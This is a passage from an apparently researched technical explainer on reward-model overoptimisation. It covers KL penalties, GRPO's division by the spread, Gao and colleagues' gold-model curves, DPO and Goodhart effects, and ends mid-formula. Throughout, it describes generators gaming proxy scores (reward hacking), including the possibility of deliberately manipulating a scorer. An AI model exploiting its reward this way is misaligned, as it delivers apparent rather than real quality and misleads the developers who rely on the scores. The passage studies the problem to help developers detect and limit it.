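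maximise: average score − β × KL(trained generator, starting generator)

The coefficient β sets how heavily the generator is penalised for moving away from its starting point. Suppose a summary scores 1.2, and training has made it 20 times as likely as it was before. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.3 and leaves a reward of 0.9. Software usually calculates the penalty separately for each word or piece of a word, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, and adds the score only at the end.

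Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the generator from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much depends on β:

p_best(y) is proportional to p_start(y) × e^(score(y)/β)

When β is small, slight differences in score can largely determine which captions the generator produces. For example, if two captions were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.1, the best possible generator under this objective is 2.7 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring one when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01.

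KL divergence measures optimisation pressure well within one method but poorly across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some changes to a generator also increase the divergence without affecting the score. A model 6 nats from its start after reinforcement learning may therefore have been under different pressure from one 6 nats away through best-of-n.

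Developers often leave out the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this is safe for mathematics, where a fixed rule checks the final answer and stays accurate however far the model drifts. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the penalty out of its training objective, but it uses a language model to judge captions, so that argument doesn't apply. The objective does include clipping, which limits how much each update can gain by changing a caption's probability. But clipping compares the captioner with a recent version of itself, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

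### GRPO and division by the spread

*RubiCap* uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The generator writes a group of outputs for the same input, 64 per question in the original work, and the scorer rates them all. Each output's weight in the update, its advantage, is:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

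An output above the group's average becomes more likely and one below it less likely. The original version also includes a KL penalty. The division puts all inputs on a common scale, but it also discards the size of the differences between the scores. Here are two groups of five captions:

| Caption | Scores with clear differences | Scores with a near tie | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
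| A | 0.20 | 0.497 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.499 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.501 | +0.5 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.503 | +1.5 |

Both groups have a mean of 0.50. The standard deviation is 0.2 in the first and 0.002 in the second, so the advantages are identical after the division. Caption E in the second group beats the average by 0.003, which may be only noise in the scorer, yet it gets as strong a push as a caption that beats its group's average by 0.30. Software often adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, 10^−9 in the version *AutoRule* (2025) describes. This prevents division by zero but has no visible effect on a spread of 0.002.

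Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. Reward models tend to give nearly identical scores to similar images generated from the same prompt, and the division then magnifies any small bias that separates those scores. In their experiments, one reward model's scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark in style. The division lets a bias steer the training even if it would otherwise be too small to matter, though it can't create the bias.

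The problem is less severe with right-or-wrong rewards, which most research on GRPO uses. If seven of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and it can't be smaller unless all eight are right or all eight are wrong, in which case there is no update. With a learned scorer that gives continuous scores, the standard deviation has no such minimum and exact ties almost never occur, so even a group of practically equivalent captions produces a full-sized update.

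This difference also matters for claims about which inputs GRPO favours. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the formula gives too much weight to nearly unanimous groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the exact update size for right-or-wrong rewards. For the same contrast between right and wrong answers, a group split seven to one gets an update of 0.33 and an evenly split group gets 0.50. Without the division, the figures are 0.11 and 0.25. The division therefore raises the lopsided group's update relative to the even group's, but the even group's update is still larger.

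Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drops the division and only subtracts the mean. In the table's example, caption E would then get a weight of 0.30 in the first group and 0.003 in the second. Luo used the same weights, apart from a constant factor, for captions in 2020. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dropping the division gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the most useful ones. In a small mathematics test, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the choice made little difference, with accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs without the division and 0.526 in a run with it. However, the rewards in that test came from checking answers, so it provides little evidence about near ties from a learned scorer.

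Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the length of each output. Under the original formula, an advantage of −1 becomes −0.05 per word for a 20-word caption but only −0.005 per word for a 200-word one. Longer below-average captions therefore get a weaker push downwards per word. This can make captions grow longer during training even if length doesn't affect the score.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) compared GRPO with self-critical training, using CIDEr as the reward for both. CIDEr rose from 84.3 to 97.6 with self-critical training and to 100.0 with GRPO. GRPO also had a KL penalty and sampled five captions per image instead of one, so the comparison doesn't show how much the division contributed.

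### Following the scorer's gradient

Developers can train image generators with GRPO too, but images also allow a more direct method. An image consists of continuous values, and most learned scorers are neural networks whose output changes smoothly with those values. The developer generates an image, scores it, and uses calculus to work out how a small change in each pixel value would affect the score. Continuing the calculation back through the generator shows how to change each of its parameters to raise the score. The developer then updates the generator accordingly, without the trial and error that reinforcement learning requires.

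Reinforcement learning gets a single number from the scorer for each image, while the gradient of the score contains one for every pixel value, or 786,432 for a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. If making one patch slightly darker would raise the score, the gradient shows this even if the generator has never produced a darker version.

This route needs access to the scorer's weights, which rules out a commercial judge that only returns text. It also doesn't work directly for captions, because a captioner chooses whole words, and there is no word partway between "dog" and "cat" for the scorer to rate.

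## How true quality changes as the pressure rises

As a developer optimises a generator harder for a proxy score, true quality usually rises for a while and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps climbing. Stiennon and colleagues found this pattern when they trained summarisers against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries with higher rewards were worse. The team also tried best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 summaries. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected by the word-overlap metric ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model.

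Each point on such a curve requires many human judgements. Measuring how the curve depends on the reward model's size or training data would require far more, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of the human judges.

### A reward model in the role of the raters

In their experiment, Gao and colleagues defined an output's true quality as its score from one large reward model, the gold model. This gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team had a generator answer a wide range of written instructions, then used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They kept 10,000 pairs for checking and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, which supplied the proxy scores.

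The team then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the generator. They normalised the gold scores so that the starting generator averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. They could follow the gold score well past its peak because the gold model can easily score any number of outputs.

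### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the starting one. These formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes the loss that builds up with distance. Both have to be estimated from measurements, separately for each method.

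Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score is 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2, and it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. That peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400. At d = 5 the gold score is back to zero, the same as with no optimisation. Nobody would get that far with best-of-n, because 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples for each input. With 60,000 samples, the gold score is still 1.16.

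The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at a gold score of 1.8 when d is about 4.5 (20 nats), and returns to zero at about 12.2 (148 nats). At twice the peak distance, the best-of-n curve has lost its whole gain, while the reinforcement learning curve keeps 61% of its peak gain, whatever the values of a and b. However, a training run can easily cover these distances just by continuing, so losing the whole gain is a practical danger in reinforcement learning, though hardly in best-of-n.

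The best-of-n formula has stronger evidence than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the gold scores well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several and keeping the one that extrapolated best. That formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score with either method.

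The two methods look more alike when the measure of pressure is the proxy score instead of KL divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, but it then peaks at a higher gold score. In a similar earlier result from Stiennon and colleagues, people judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good when their average rewards were equal.

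### Scorer size, data and generator size

Larger proxies withstood more pressure. For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, all the proxies could be fitted with the same value of a, and only b changed, falling as the proxies grew. A small fall in b can move this curve's peak a long way, because the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 2.2.

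More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686 on fresh pairs, where guessing gives 0.693. Training on them four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The 2,000 figure is not a general minimum. Gao and colleagues note that larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to this experiment.

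Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising, because a more capable generator might be expected to find the scorer's flaws sooner. The larger generator started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for generators that can deliberately manipulate a scorer, which they did not think theirs could do. Current models are far more capable, so the result for generator size may not apply to them.

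### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't change the gold score, so it made the generators look better without improving them. Penalised generators did stop drifting sooner, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence would have given the same gold score.

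The team has less confidence in this result than in the others. In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao said the result had not always appeared under other training settings, although it had also appeared in other environments. He guessed that the higher proxy scores come from the extra training steps that a penalised run needs to cover the same distance.

Other sources disagree about how much a penalty helps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence but requires more training steps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested several penalty strengths and found that the gold score rose consistently only while the generator stayed close to its start. Its explanation is that distance is a poor guide to where a scorer is reliable, because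 some distant outputs may resemble the scorer's training data while some nearby ones don't. A penalty may therefore help more than early stopping under some settings, but the developer still has to choose how far to optimise.

### Repeated rounds with fresh comparisons

Developers often optimise in rounds. After each round they collect comparisons of the optimised generator's outputs, train a new reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve, without running the experiment, that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds would add b × d × ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds the most, because ln k rises by 0.69, compared with 0.29 from three to four. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

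*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports experiments with up to four rounds of RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. After a single round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats. With four rounds and all the comparisons pooled, it stayed positive beyond that point, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

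These good results depended on restarting every round from the original generator. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended. When Wolf and colleagues trained that way, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. New comparisons improved the scorer but did not repair a generator that had already overoptimised.

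### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and σ the standard deviation of the gold scores. Let p be the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given input. The average gain in gold score then has an upper limit:

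gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Leaving out the constants, the gain grows as the square root of either K or ln M, whichever is smaller.

The proof assumes that the gold scores of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve, and it derives one limit from K and another from M. The limit from K exists because the starting generator chooses responses independently of their gold scores, and a generator only K nats away can't concentrate very heavily on the rare excellent ones. By a standard inequality, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For comparison, best-of-n has a KL divergence of roughly ln n, and the highest of n draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average when n is large, which matches the bound with K = ln n.

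The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because the labels contain information only about the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM on average suit a given input. Choosing a response that was not compared brings no gain on average. The best possible result is to find the highest-scoring of the roughly 2pM suitable responses, which gives an expected gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

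Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the limit. With M comparisons, the developer can compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses and so learn the full ranking of that set. Choosing high-ranked responses from the set comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when K and M are large. This also holds when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry noise model.

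Under this rule, a hundredfold increase in data yields only about 25% more improvement. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 8.0 to 12.6, and its square root from 2.83 to 3.55.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A separate model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. They repeated this with a second method, which gives high-scoring responses more weight instead of picking one. With noiseless labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it explained 95% to 96%.

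The results show steeply diminishing returns and clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which accounted for only 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy under best-of-n. They barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which accounted for 99.2% and 99.0% respectively in the same test. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin. The difference matters for forecasts, because growth in proportion to ln M would turn the 25% into 58%. Neither percentage is a measurement, since the fitted curves also include a free constant.

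### When to stop

The proxy score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so finding the peak requires an independent measure of quality at several levels of pressure. Outside the laboratory, that means human ratings.

For best-of-n, two accurate measurements are enough in principle to predict the peak. Suppose raters put the gain at 0.8 for n = 6 (d of about 1) and at 1.2 for n = 150 (d of about 2). Solving the formula gives a = 1 and b = 0.2, the values in the earlier example, with the peak at about 1,400 samples. Real ratings are noisy, and a small error can move the predicted peak a long way. If the second measurement came out as 1.3, the predicted peak would be at about 60,000 samples. Because the curve is flat near the top, using that many samples would lose only 7% of the possible gain, but it would waste a great deal of computing.

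Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near ln(pM). Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula doesn't give a stopping point by itself, but it does indicate how far to move one when the number of comparisons changes. With a hundred times as many comparisons, K can rise by about 4.6 nats, which in best-of-n means about a hundred times as many samples.

The recommendation also has a gap, because the gain can peak before K reaches ln(pM). The theorem limits what anyone could achieve with the data, and a developer who used the data perfectly would see the gain level off rather than fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it fell, because the trained proxies had errors that the theorem's ideal scorer would not have.

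The recommended values can't be carried over to reinforcement learning either. Aouad and colleagues did not train a generator, and both of their methods select from existing outputs. For 300,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is at most 12.6 nats, whereas Wolf and colleagues' best generators kept their advantage between 50 and 200 nats. For a trained captioner or chatbot, it is safer to save versions during training, have people rate outputs from each, and keep the best version.

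### Training directly on preferences

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on people's choices between outputs, using a score that comes from the generator's own probabilities:

implicit score(y) = β × ln(p_trained(y) / p_start(y))

This is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, rearranged to give the score, without a constant that cancels when two outputs are compared. DPO puts the implicit scores into the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred caption 20 times as likely as at the start and the rejected caption half as likely. Their implicit scores are 0.30 and −0.07, which implies a 59% chance that a rater prefers the first. With a smaller β, the generator has to move further from its starting point to fit the same choices.

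In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality declines even when there is no separate scorer to exploit. They trained summarisers with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each combination of size and method. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts. As the KL divergence increased, the summarisers' win rate rose and then fell. Each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the pattern across many runs is better evidence than any single dip.

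When β was small, most summarisers peaked in quality after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then declined. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that the generator's size hardly mattered, but in direct training the generator is also the implicit scorer, so a larger generator means a larger scorer.

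Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well when the win rate replaced the gold score. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the results support a rise and then a fall in quality but don't establish which equation describes it. Training statistics gave no useful warning of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation, among models of the same size, between summary quality and how accurately the implicit scores predicted people's choices.

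This happens partly because the loss depends only on outputs that people have compared. Suppose captions A and B start out equally likely, and one of two raters prefers A while the other prefers B. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely. A generator that produces each caption half the time has the same loss as one that produces each 1% of the time and produces caption C, which nobody has judged, the other 98% of the time.

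Methods that draw new outputs during training seem to lose less true quality than methods that train on a fixed set of comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which both kinds of method overoptimised, but those using fixed data declined more. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the difference. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to the restraint built into the DPO loss, which approximates a KL penalty only while the generator is close to its starting point. As the generator moves away, the restraint still acts on the outputs in the fixed data but does little to control the new ones.

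### A gold model is not a person

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so it leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. That gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective, in leogao's view. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may make similar mistakes. If so, a proxy would agree with a gold model more closely than with people.

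The gold model's own mistakes are easy to find. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55. By gold score, the change from the sponge to the potholes would count as an improvement.

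The choice of gold model can determine whether a decline appears at all. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes the same kind of training with three sources of preferences, each of which also judged the results. Quality rose and then fell with human preferences and with a varied group of simulated raters whose labels included random errors. It did not fall with a single GPT-4 prompt as the rater, although that prompt agreed with people more often than the simulated group did. The GPT-4 prompt also rated best-of-1,024 much higher than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO's answers to a reference model's 55% of the time and best-of-1,024's answers only 51% of the time.

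*AlpacaFarm* suggests that the difference is partly due to inconsistent human labels. A single human label disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, and inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. Inconsistency can't be the whole cause, because Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent and the gold score still fell. But it may make the decline start earlier. A stopping point chosen with a consistent gold model would then come too late for a generator trained on human judgements.

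## Why an accurate score can still be exploited

A scorer can agree closely with people on ordinary outputs and still lead a generator towards bad ones. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect. Regressional effects come from selecting on random error in the score. Extremal effects come from reaching outputs where the score no longer tracks quality as it usually does. Causal effects occur when someone changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Adversarial effects occur when an agent with its own goals manipulates the measure.

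### Selecting on noise

Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality. Captions with very high proxy scores then tend to be good, but they also tend to have had lucky errors. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of a high score is real. It is exact when quality and error both follow a bell curve:

expected quality = mean quality + (proxy score − mean proxy score) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

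Here V stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, half of any advantage in proxy score is real. If quality and error both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the proxy score has a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning caption has a proxy score of about 4.6 and a true quality of about 2.3. A perfect scorer would have picked a caption with a quality of 3.2.

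| Captions drawn | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The proxy overstates quality by more in each row, but quality still rises. The formula gives a straight line that slopes upwards, so harder selection always raises quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can't explain the decline they observed. Either the noise had a different distribution or another effect contributed to the decline.

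Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that quality still rises without limit when the error depends on quality, as long as the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error. They call the effect benign, although the scorer gets worse at telling the best outputs apart. In the example above, the correlation between proxy score and quality is 0.71 across all captions but only about 0.25 within the top thousandth.

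### Outputs unlike the training data

A learned scorer also makes systematic errors, and these can be small on the outputs people rated but large elsewhere. Suppose a caption's quality depends only on its length, L words, and equals L − L²/50. Quality rises up to 25 words and falls after that. If raters see only captions of 5 to 15 words, a scorer can fit their ratings with the straight line 8 + 0.6 × (L − 10), which is never off by more than half a point in that range. At 25 words the line gives 17, while the true quality is 12.5. At 50 words it gives 32, while the true quality is 0. If a generator writes longer and longer captions to raise its proxy score, the captions will first improve and then get worse, while the score keeps rising.

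Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as an extremal effect caused by an insufficient model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and points out that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal effects caused most of the decline in their experiments. If so, larger proxies held up better because they were more robust on unfamiliar outputs.

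A scorer can have a low average error on fresh outputs from the original generator and still be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that accuracy on one distribution of outputs doesn't guarantee accuracy on the distribution that optimisation produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference in accuracy between the two the reward-model generalisation gap.

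In the earlier example, the scorer misjudges one caption in a thousand. If scores run from 0 to 1 and its only mistake is to give that worthless caption a 1, its average error on the original captions is 0.001. If no other caption scores 1, a generator trained without restraint will still end up writing only the worthless one. Its regret, the gap between the best achievable quality and the quality it delivers, is then as large as it can be. Best-of-n with a small n limits the damage because it can raise the average error by at most a factor of n.

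More comparisons don't necessarily stop a generator from exploiting a reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues about linear reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The fitted model converges on the true reward as comparisons accumulate, yet a generator trained on it can still fail. Training on a pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of outputs with uncertain estimates, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs well enough. For example, if caption A has an estimated score of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and caption B has 1.5, give or take 1.0, the plain method ranks B higher and the pessimistic method ranks A higher.

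### Heavy-tailed error

The formula for noise selection is based on the assumption that large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to protect true quality when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then affect one output in a billion, and their average size is 1,500. A generator that raises their share to 1% and otherwise stays the same gains 15 points of average proxy score, for a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the share of errors above 100,000 to one output in 10,000, it gains the same 15 points for a divergence of 0.0024 nats. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.00024 points. The other 9,999 outputs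 are no better than before. If the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0024 nats could raise the average score by at most 0.07 points.

If a proxy score is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, the theorem guarantees that some generator has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original generator. If true quality is not also heavy-tailed, this generator is no better than the original. The proof covers language models because they build a text piece by piece and the score depends only on the finished text.

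The theorem proves that such generators exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, and quality might then still improve. The problem also cannot arise when the score is bounded. Polos scores lie between 0 and 1, so their errors cannot reach 1,000, and CLIPScore is also bounded.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality indefinitely if quality and error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

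Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems for simple selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider quality that lies between fixed limits and an independent error whose tail follows a power law. As selection becomes stricter, average quality rises, then falls sharply back to its level without selection. Noise alone can therefore cause a decline if it is heavy-tailed. As a rough guide, selection can become counterproductive when the share of outputs kept is below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy score and quality. With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

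Real reward models don't seem to have such tails, at least in the limited tests so far. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and 16,000 texts from a chatbot with the larger model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The team then searched for strings that the larger model would rate very highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts. A chatbot that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points for a divergence of 13 nats, a very small gain for so large a divergence. A better search might find more extreme scores.

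### When the error depends on quality

Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a decline, yet Gao and colleagues found one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because people may also dislike the features that produce a large error.

The paper describes a scorer that fails even though its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exactly right about captions with a quality above 1 or below −1, but it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the ordinary captions in between. Captions that score 2 then have an average quality of 0.87, while captions that score 4 average only 0.29, because outstanding captions are so rare that almost every caption that scores 4 is an ordinary one with a large error. The paper gives the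 eventual average as 0, but it actually rises slowly back towards 1 at very high scores, without ever exceeding it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting strictly by score can lower average quality without limit. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thicker for worse outputs, so strict selection favours the worst outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a case in which a thinner power-law tail makes quality fall faster, because of how the errors depend on quality. The average, variance and tail thickness of a scorer's errors are therefore not enough to establish that the scorer is safe to optimise against.

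El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm. They drew 100,000 settings for it and scored each with a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's taste. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, yet the top-rated setting had a true value of 986, while the best setting had 56,539. They don't regard this toy example as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that the top-rated choice can be far from the best even when the correlation is high.

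### Causal and adversarial effects

Quality and a feature such as length can correlate because both have the same cause. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A scorer may learn to reward length, and a generator can then add words without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "causal" only when someone intervenes in this way, rather than selecting among existing cases. By that definition, training a captioner carries a causal risk because it can learn to pad its captions. Choosing among existing captions does not carry that risk, and the longest of several ordinary captions may well be the most informative.

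In a standard example of an adversarial effect, the authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed the snakes. The breeders understood the measure and had their own reasons to raise it. Gao and colleagues did not think their generators could do anything similar, so their curves provide no evidence about this kind of effect.

### How rarely one reward can safely replace another

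In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy would be safe however a developer optimised it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the kitchen is worth 1 point to the owner and 0 under the proxy. Cleaning the attic one day in ten and otherwise doing nothing averages 0.1 points under both, so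 the proxy scores it higher even though it is worth less to the owner.

By the main theorem, this is nearly always possible. If a set of policies allows every small adjustment of probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

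Captioners assign probabilities to captions, so the theorem's condition is easy to meet. Suppose three captions have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.6 and 1, which ranks them perfectly. One captioner always writes the middle caption, while another writes the best caption 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. The second captioner has higher average true quality (0.55 against 0.50) but a lower average proxy score (0.55 against 0.60). To avoid every such reversal, the proxy would have to equal true quality apart from a change of scale.

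For a finite set of policies, however, such as a handful of finished models, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that does not simply reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies must not all be mixtures along a single line. Three captioners break this condition if one always writes A, one always writes B and one alternates between them. Any two rewards that distinguish A from B rank the three in either the same order or the reverse order. Even the corrected theorem doesn't help a developer find a safe proxy or check whether an existing one is safe.

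### Why limited optimisation can still help

The unhackability theorem describes the worst case, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never come across it. They also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and hacking occurred in five. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before deploying it.

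A much weaker guarantee may be enough for that purpose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable on just two policies, the original one and the one that is best under the repaired proxy. If the proxy rates the new policy higher, then the new policy is no worse than the original under the true reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove both a warning and a reassurance. Their warning concerns extremely capable agents that can bring about a vast range of outcomes. To keep such an agent from causing a catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

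bits ≥ D / p

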